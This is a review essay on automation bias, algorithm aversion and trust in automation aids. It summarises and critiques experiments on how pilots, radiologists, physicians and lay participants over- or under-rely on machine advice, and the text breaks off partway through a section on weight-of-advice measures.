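# Automation bias, algorithm aversion and trust in algorithms: what studies of human decisions measure and what they miss

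## Deciding with a machine's advice: the basic situation and the three research traditions

Many decisions at work now begin with advice from a machine. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, or a cockpit display warns the crew of an engine fire. An *aid* is any automated system, algorithm or AI model that gives advice, an alert or a proposed decision to a person, who then decides what to do.

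Psychologists and engineers have studied how people decide with a machine's advice for decades, because people sometimes follow the advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Research on *automation bias* grew out of studies of pilots and plant operators, and it mainly covers people who fail to catch a machine's errors. Research on *algorithm aversion* comes from the psychology of judgment and covers people who reject a formula that would have served them better. Researchers in a third tradition, *trust in automation*, study what people expect of the machine and how far that expectation explains what they do.

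### One scan, four outcomes

Suppose a radiologist is reading a mammogram and has to give it a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. A program shows her the category it has computed, which may be right or wrong, and she may follow it or not.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
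| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Reliance* is observable behaviour, the extent to which her decision follows the aid. *Over-reliance* is following the aid when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, as far as her information allows.

Suppose the program is right on 90 scans in 100, the radiologist working alone is right on 80, and nothing in the images tells her which ten the program got wrong. If she always follows the program, she makes ten errors, all from over-reliance. If she ignores it, she makes twenty, at least ten of them from under-reliance. A researcher who counted only over-reliance could easily rank ignoring the program above following it, even though ignoring it leads to twice as many errors.

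The table is also hard to fill in, because an observer can't tell whether a person followed the aid or already agreed with it. The usual remedy is to record the person's own judgment first. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did this with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Each person classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The researchers counted both groups as rejecting right advice in about 45%.

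Both pairs of figures are easy to misread. The percentages are shares of all these trials, and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. Among trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate by regression that the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The 45% is more doubtful, because Kahn and colleagues count a person as following advice only if the person switches to the recommended answer. Their total for the public, 1,592 trials, is close to the number of *all* easy trials with AI advice (702 people did five trials each, and 45% of those trials had AI advice, which makes about 1,580). So the count of rejected right advice probably includes many people who already had the right answer and therefore did not switch.

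### Outcomes and their explanations

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are claims about how people arrive at two outcomes, over-reliance and under-reliance on a machine's advice. A single decision is rarely enough to tell whether such a claim is true.

*Automation bias* means using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Mosier and colleagues called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that recurs in later work such as *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. It leads to over-reliance in two forms. If the program proposes the wrong category and the radiologist enters it, she makes a *commission error* by acting on wrong advice. If she misses a tumour because the program left it unmarked, she makes an *omission error*. Leaving the tumour unmarked amounts to advice that nothing is there,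 so both errors belong in the same cell of the table.

Two radiologists might accept the same wrong category from a program. One glanced at the suggestion and clicked, while the other studied the image for five minutes, found it ambiguous and used the suggestion to decide. Both over-relied on the program, but only the first shows automation bias. The related term *complacency* means checking an aid less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A complacent radiologist may go for months without an error if the program is right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention.

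*Algorithm aversion* means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that is as good or better. Here too, the behaviour alone does not reveal its cause. A radiologist who overrides a correct suggestion may dislike algorithms, or she may be sure of her own reading and would have overridden a colleague just as readily. Kahn and colleagues concede that their experiment cannot fully separate these two explanations. Researchers also define the term differently. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected 24 published definitions. Some require that the algorithm be recognisably superior, some cover any general disapproval of algorithms, and some apply only after a person has seen the algorithm make a mistake. Two experimenters can therefore agree about what their participants did but disagree about whether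 it shows aversion. The opposite finding, *algorithm appreciation*, is giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person.

### Trust as an attitude

Researchers have good reason to distinguish trusting an aid from following it, although everyday speech treats them as the same. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed earlier work that treated trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the state of risk that results from acting. They defined *trust* as the attitude that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain.

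They borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances permit. The radiologist may trust the program but not open it, because it takes two minutes to load and forty patients are waiting. She may also distrust it but follow it at the end of a long shift. A researcher who defined trust as reliance would mistake the effects of workload and self-confidence for trust.

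Lee and See also use the terms *calibration* and *resolution* to describe how well trust fits the aid. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the aid's capability, with overtrust meaning more trust than the capability warrants and distrust meaning less. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. If the program is excellent on some kinds of breast tissue and poor on others, a radiologist who trusts it equally on all of them has poor resolution, even if her trust is right on average.

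The aircraft experiment shows how far attitude and behaviour can diverge. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

### Why people fail to catch the machine's errors

Research on automation bias grew out of a problem in control rooms and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, once most of the work is automated, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

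People are bad at monitoring automated equipment. Bainbridge argued from earlier vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

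Taking over is no easier, because manual skills deteriorate without practice, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this, and the process is already behaving abnormally. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

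One of Bainbridge's points applies especially to the radiologist. If a hospital installs a program because it is more accurate than people at reading scans, a person has little basis for deciding which of its results to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is too strong for most medical aids, because a doctor may have information about the patient that the program lacks, but a doctor without that information is close to the position she describes.

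Her paper is an argument from plant experience and other people's experiments, and it offers no estimate of how often operators fail. It also concentrates on one side of the table. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out both sides in a vocabulary that human factors researchers still use:

- *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions.
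- *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation.
- *Abuse* is the fault of designers and managers: they automate a function without due regard for what this does to the performance of the people who remain.

Lee and See give an example of each of the operator's two failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

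Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which even good aids produce often when the condition they detect is rare. Suppose 5 mammograms in 1,000 show a cancer, and a program flags all 5 along with 10% of the healthy scans. Only 5 of its about 105 flags are correct. A radiologist who learns to disregard the flags is right that most are false, but she will eventually miss a cancer.

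### Why people reject a formula that beats them

Judgment researchers first asked whether experts predict better than simple statistics, and only later asked why experts would not accept the findings. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that the statistical method equalled or beat informal judgment in every one of those comparisons, after they corrected the scoring of one study.

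They then describe a much larger count, covering 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the human expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. One side counted as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the experts had an advantage, because they had all the information that went into the formula and more.

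An example from graduate admissions shows how low the bar could be. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared three ways of predicting how professors would later rate psychology students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A statistical model that weighted test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Simply adding the three up with equal weights reached 0.48. (The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact gap deserves little weight. The direction matches the wider literature.)

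Dawes explained the pattern by arguing that people are good at choosing which facts matter and at identifying them in a case, but bad at combining them. In a study by Einhorn that he cites, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did.

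None of this persuaded many practitioners. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital that gave up a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had shown that any clinician did better. He suspected that people remember the cases where intuition beat the formula, and that they can see a formula's weakness in a published correlation of 0.4 but have no such figure for an expert's intuition. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this resistance algorithm aversion and studied it in laboratory experiments.

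People can have a good reason to override a formula. In Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Grove and Meehl accept such exceptions but advise experts to set a high threshold for them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides by experts improve predictions.

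### How both traditions can be right

Much of the apparent conflict between the two literatures over how people behave can be explained by differences in what the researchers presented to participants.

Automation in a control room is already running, so its errors take effect unless somebody steps in, whereas a formula in an admissions office has no effect until the committee making the decisions adopts it. Doing nothing therefore means accepting the automation but rejecting the formula. An autopilot can also work for months without a visible fault, while a formula that correlates 0.4 with the outcome is often visibly wrong. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied aids like the formula, and according to *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, most of it uses forecasting tasks.

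The researchers also count different things. Suppose a radiologist overrides her program on ten scans and is right on two. A human factors researcher sees that she caught two machine errors and wants to know how she could catch more. A judgment researcher sees that she gained two correct answers and lost eight, a net loss of six.

So the same radiologist can easily make both errors in one afternoon. She may pass quickly over the scans that the program left unmarked, then dismiss its risk score for a patient she has known for years. In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies name both automation bias and algorithmic aversion as hazards of reading scans with AI. Correcting one error can worsen the other. A warning to be more sceptical will reduce over-reliance, but it will also increase under-reliance unless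 it helps her tell right advice from wrong.

### The first day and the end of the first year

The aircraft survey took a median of 12 minutes. It is a *one-shot study*, which measures a single decision or short session and does not return to the same people later. Such a study can show how a radiologist treats a program's suggestion on the day the hospital installs it. She has not used the program before, so she probably reads the image much as she always has, looks at the suggested category with some curiosity, and has only the vendor's claim about how often it is wrong.

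A year later she has seen thousands of the program's suggestions. She may have learned which kinds of scan it handles badly, and so rely on it more appropriately than she did at first. Or she may have stopped looking closely at anything it leaves unmarked, as Bainbridge would expect after a long run of acceptable performance. She may have become worse at reading scans unaided, for lack of practice. Her department may also have changed how it works, for instance by giving her more scans per hour because the program was supposed to save time.

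Her year with the program is a *longitudinal workflow*, in which the same people do connected work with the same aid over weeks, months or years. Her *sustained performance* is the quality of her decisions over that whole period, including the days when the aid fails or is taken away. Her accuracy with the program running is only part of this. For example, two radiologists may read equally well with the program in month twelve, one because she still examines every image and the other because she relies on a program that is usually right. The first will read more accurately than the second when the program goes down.

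## How experiments produce and count automation bias

A good aid fails so rarely that a researcher who waited for real failures would collect very few of them. Experimenters therefore plant failures, usually in a design like this:

1. Participants get a task that they could do unaided, such as watching gauges or diagnosing patients.
2. Some of them also get an aid that is usually right. A control group does the same task without it.
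3. At moments the experimenter has chosen, the aid either stays silent about a problem or recommends something wrong.
4. The correct answer remains available from another source, for example the gauges themselves.
5. The experimenter counts the omission and commission errors that result.

People also miss problems without an aid, so only the additional misses in the aided group, compared with the control group, suggest automation bias. The control group provides no such baseline for commission errors because it receives no recommendations to follow.

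### One hundred events in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used this design with a simulated flight task. The detailed figures come from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA.

Eighty students took part, one at a time. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, the task that demanded the most consistent attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Eight runs of a little over eight minutes each contained 100 such events.

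Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The table gives the average number of events that students handled correctly. The "about 6" is the total minus the other rows.

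| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

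Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 1999 paper that participants without automation "out-performed their counterparts" who had the aid. They did so on the planted failures, but over all 100 events the aided students got five more right. Which group does better depends on how many failures the experimenter plants. At the rates in the table, the aid lowered a student's score by about half an event each time it failed and raised it by about an eighth of an event each time it was right. The two groups would have tied if the aid had failed on roughly 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming that students treated a worse aid in the same way.

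The aided students did not simply obey the aid, although their average score was almost exactly the 88 they would have got by doing so. On average, they caught 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures and got wrong 5.0 of the 88 events on which it was right. They also underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently make errors by following a machine even when they think it is worse than it is.

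### Steady reliability and ready-made decisions

An aid that fails at a steady rate may be harder to monitor than one whose reliability varies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in a 1993 study of what they called automation-induced complacency. Their participants, who were not pilots, did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any fault the system missed.

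For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, against more than 80% when it varied. Average reliability was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from keeping it constant. When the experimenters removed the tracking and fuel tasks, leaving only the monitoring, participants detected nearly all the failures even at constant reliability.

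The experiment was small, and even its better system missed one fault in eight, a rate no airline would accept. The results still give some support to Bainbridge's remark about operators and long runs of acceptable performance, at least for people who have other tasks.

The form of the advice may matter too. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved the pilots' decisions when the advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The difference in the pilots' decisions between right and wrong advice was larger for the aid that recommended an action.

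In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system, either by hand or with one of three aids. The simplest aid only diagnosed faults, while the most automated one would also carry out the whole repair if the student agreed. Students showed signs of complacency and automation bias with all three aids, to about the same degree.

### Wrong advice to doctors

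Clinical researchers often use a stricter count. In a 2012 review of clinical decision aids, Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting *negative consultations*, in which a doctor gives the right answer, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. This count leaves out doctors who would have been wrong anyway. In the studies they reviewed, the rate was between 6% and 11%.

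*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to pathology. Twenty-eight trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of cases were negative consultations.

Some of these reversals, counted in the 7%, may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to shift estimates toward the AI's. Experts who estimate the same patch twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same number, and the experiment had no condition in which they repeated the task without AI.

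Negative consultations can also be rare even when a person often defers to wrong advice. Suppose a program is wrong on 10 scans in 100, and a radiologist has judged 8 of those 10 correctly before she sees its output. If she switches to the wrong answer on 4 of them, negative consultations make up only 4% of her scans, but she abandoned half of the correct judgements that the program contradicted. A more accurate program would lower the 4% even if her behaviour stayed the same.

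Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammography experiment produced much larger numbers. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists gave BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

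| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. But readers in both columns had a suggestion, so the gap of about 60 points for the inexperienced group combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. It is unknown how much worse these readers did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

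A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when reading alone and 23% when they saw the mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

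Both imaging studies suggest that experience at least partly protects readers from automation bias. This may not be true in every field, since Mosier and colleagues found in one study that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors.

How much automation bias an experiment finds also depends on which decisions it records. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose both a BI-RADS category and a management plan for each patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, their categories were not significantly less accurate in the statistical sense, but their management plans were clearly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where a resident had the category right, the resident still changed the plan to fit the wrong estimate. Recording only the categories would have missed most of the effect.

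Language models give doctors advice in prose, with reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of this advice in a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

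Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases, and the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, the loss in the other three was about twice the average loss. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

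The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among physicians trained in AI. But both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether physicians do worse with an aid that is wrong half the time than with no aid.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, participants must answer. In practice, a person can decline to decide, and an unsure doctor can order another test or ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether AI advice changes how often people decline.

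The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some participants could also see answers from a language model. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention so that the model would make up answers, and its answers were almost always wrong.

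In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, they were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

Participants with AI also gave far fewer correct answers. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, people who had no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI almost never declined to answer, so they got about 90% of all questions wrong, compared with about 45% for those without it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it on a 100-point scale.

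The same three experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the payment would make people decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no such interaction. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payment before every question, the share of declined answers rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Paid participants also requested advice less often when they had the choice, and with AI they gave more correct answers, though still fewer than people without AI.

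The advice was wrong by design, so following the AI did not serve the participants well. Marcoccia and colleagues also conclude that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool". That does not follow, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person can know beforehand. The participants did not know that the advice was designed to be wrong. Anyone used to a current chatbot had some reason to expect a correct answer, and the researchers found that newer models often got five of the six questions right.

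Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering whenever their chance of being right exceeded 50%. Those with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimates answering was usually the better choice. They misjudged how likely they were to be right, and their decision to answer followed from that estimate.

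The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because some participants must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed in favour of an AI's wrong one. But a person who is only 40% sure of a colour can reasonably defer to a source that seems better informed. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with an AI that is usually right remains untested. If "I don't know" answers fell by the same amount with that AI, people would be responding to the mere presence of an answer. A larger fall would mean that they take some account of its quality.

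### Why people stop checking

Evidence for the most obvious explanation, that an aid saves effort, is mixed. Students in the study by Manzey and colleagues reported a lower workload with an aid and did better on their side tasks than students who worked by hand. In the cockpit simulation, though, aided and unaided students rated the task as equally difficult, said they had tried equally hard, and tracked the moving target about equally well. Neither their ratings nor their tracking showed that the aid saved effort. The film experiments provide somewhat better evidence that motivation matters, because payments of a few cents made people consult the AI less.

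Another explanation is divided attention. The most direct support comes from the 1993 monitoring study, in which people missed failures while also tracking and managing fuel but easily caught them when monitoring was their only task. But radiologists follow wrong suggestions even when their only task is to read one image, so competing tasks are not necessary for the bias. Time pressure also limits attention, and its effects are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which it increased reliance and another in which it reduced it. In their own study, pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

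People may also feel that they share responsibility with the machine. After the flight task, Skitka asked students whether the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility. Agreement correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors among 39 students. Because they answered after the task, students who had relied heavily on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

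Experiments that change responsibility directly have had less consistent results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may also have differed from the others in many other ways. In a later experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their errors.

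Skitka also tested whether a second person helps, by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flight task. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directives did not help either, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. Only explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, and it had no effect on omission errors.

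This pattern makes some sense. A student who knows about commission errors can check the gauge when an instruction appears. To avoid omission errors, the student must watch all the gauges constantly, because nothing on the screen indicates when to look.

The effort of checking is another possible explanation. In the life-support simulation, operators must click on a reading to see it, it stays visible for only ten seconds, and verifying a diagnosis usually takes two to four readings. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check less as this effort grew. A physician who wants to verify a chatbot's diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again, which takes nearly as much effort as diagnosing it without the chatbot.

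Making recommendations easier to check seems to help. In a follow-up trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so they both prompted physicians to check the recommendations and gave them new information about which ones to doubt, and the trial cannot separate these two effects.

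### When rare checking is the right amount

Checking less may be the right thing to do when the aid is reliable and checking takes a lot of time or effort. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection in 2000 and argued that a researcher can call an operator complacent only after working out how often an ideal operator would check and showing that the real one checks less.

A simple calculation shows the force of the point. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from an undetected error and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays only when

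*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a clerk uses a program that fills in forms. Checking a form takes 30 seconds and always catches an error, while an undetected error takes 20 minutes to fix. Checking saves time only if the program is wrong on more than 2.5% of forms. If it is wrong on 1%, the clerk should check none of them, but researchers would usually count every error that gets through as a commission error. A missed error does far more harm in radiology, so even a very reliable program may be worth checking on every scan.

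A person who has several things to watch may miss something elsewhere while she checks on an automated aid. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will sometimes be looking at another display when the aid fails, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the ideal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and its results support part of the objection. When applied to existing data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. However, they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less efficient.

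The cockpit experiment suggests that students with the aid checked too little. Students without it had to watch all the gauges and the map themselves, yet their tracking was not significantly worse. Looking at the gauges therefore seems to have interfered very little with tracking, and aided students who had looked as often would have caught more of the aid's failures. However, a non-significant difference among 80 people does not prove that there was no interference. Skitka also didn't tell students how much good tracking was worth relative to catching events, so nobody can calculate exactly how often they should have looked.

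In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that a claim of complacency needs a standard, but argued that experiments with the life-support simulation had supplied one. Operators have to click to see each reading, so the computer records exactly what they checked. Because each fault has known symptoms, the experimenter also knows which readings are needed to confirm a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues used this method in two experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis. These participants had generally not opened the readings they needed, and only a minority of those who had opened all of them made the error.

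This improves on counting errors because it measures checking directly, but it still falls short of what Moray and Inagaki asked for. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis are those that would make an operator certain, and the formula above shows that certainty is not always worth the readings it requires. An operator who skips one may therefore have checked optimally, even though the check was incomplete.

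The objection that a check may not be worth the effort has much less force against people who do check and still go wrong. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors can arise in three ways: some people do not open the relevant readings, some see the contradiction and discount it, and some open the readings without taking them in. Pilots in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues showed something similar to the third failure, since they were prone to "remember" cues that had never appeared. The objection can excuse only the first group. The other two have already made the effort, and where the readings are more reliable than the aid, "bias" is a fair name for discounting them or failing to take them in.

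## How experiments measure algorithm aversion and appreciation

Experiments on algorithm aversion compare how people treat an algorithm's forecast with how they treat a human's. Experimenters rarely need to plant failures, because an imperfect algorithm is usually enough. They mostly use one of two procedures. In the betting procedure, people choose in advance whose forecasts will determine their pay. In the revision procedure, people make an estimate, see advice and then revise their estimate. The best-known evidence that people avoid algorithms comes from the betting procedure, and much of the evidence that people prefer them comes from the revision procedure.

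### Betting on a model or on oneself

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play the part of a university admissions officer. They predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, from facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

Most participants began with 15 practice rounds. Some made forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts with the true results, and some did both. A control group skipped this stage. Before forecasting the results of ten new students, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

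Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it significantly less often than people who had not. Seeing the errors in their own forecasts did not significantly reduce how often people bet on those forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments on ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They found it again when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

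Participants who saw only the model's forecasts had some reason to reject it, because they learned that it missed by about 23 percentiles on average but not that their own forecasts would miss by about 27. The group that saw both the model's and a human's forecasts is therefore more informative. Across the experiments, 83% of this group saw the model beat the human over the practice rounds, yet the group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. Among those who saw the model win, the difference remained significant in three of the four experiments that tested it. In the admissions task the model's lead was modest, and the reported sample sizes imply that only 61 of 90 people saw it win.

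People who lost confidence in the model after seeing it perform were judging it more accurately. In the larger airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. People who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer but still far too optimistic. People went wrong when they chose between the model and the human. Most of those who were equally confident in both chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

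The result also depends on how the experimenter pays people. In a variation on the admissions task, fewer people chose the model when any forecast within 20 percentiles earned the bonus than when the bonus depended on average error. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts, while their confidence in the model stayed about the same.

### A small amount of control

Betting on all ten forecasts is an all-or-nothing choice, and people rarely use advice that way. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), let some participants change the model's forecasts. The researchers told 288 people that a model predicted school students' percentiles on a maths test with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. When people had to use the model's 20 forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% when they could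 adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

How far people could adjust a model's forecasts made little difference to whether they chose to use it. In another experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. The forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, so an adjustment of 2 could hardly improve them. People therefore seem to have wanted some say in the result, however small. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors than the group that could not.

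In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The wish for control is therefore not specific to algorithms, and some apparent algorithm aversion may be reluctance to hand a decision to any imperfect forecaster.

The other result comes from an airline experiment in a working-paper version of the study. People allowed to overrule 10 of 20 forecasts chose the model more often than people offered a fixed model (77% versus 47%), but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. An experimenter who recorded only the choice would have counted the permission to overrule as a clear improvement. Some who chose the model changed its forecasts by large amounts, and those who declined it forecast especially badly.

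### Moving toward the advice

The revision procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, gives a graded measure. *Weight of advice* is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

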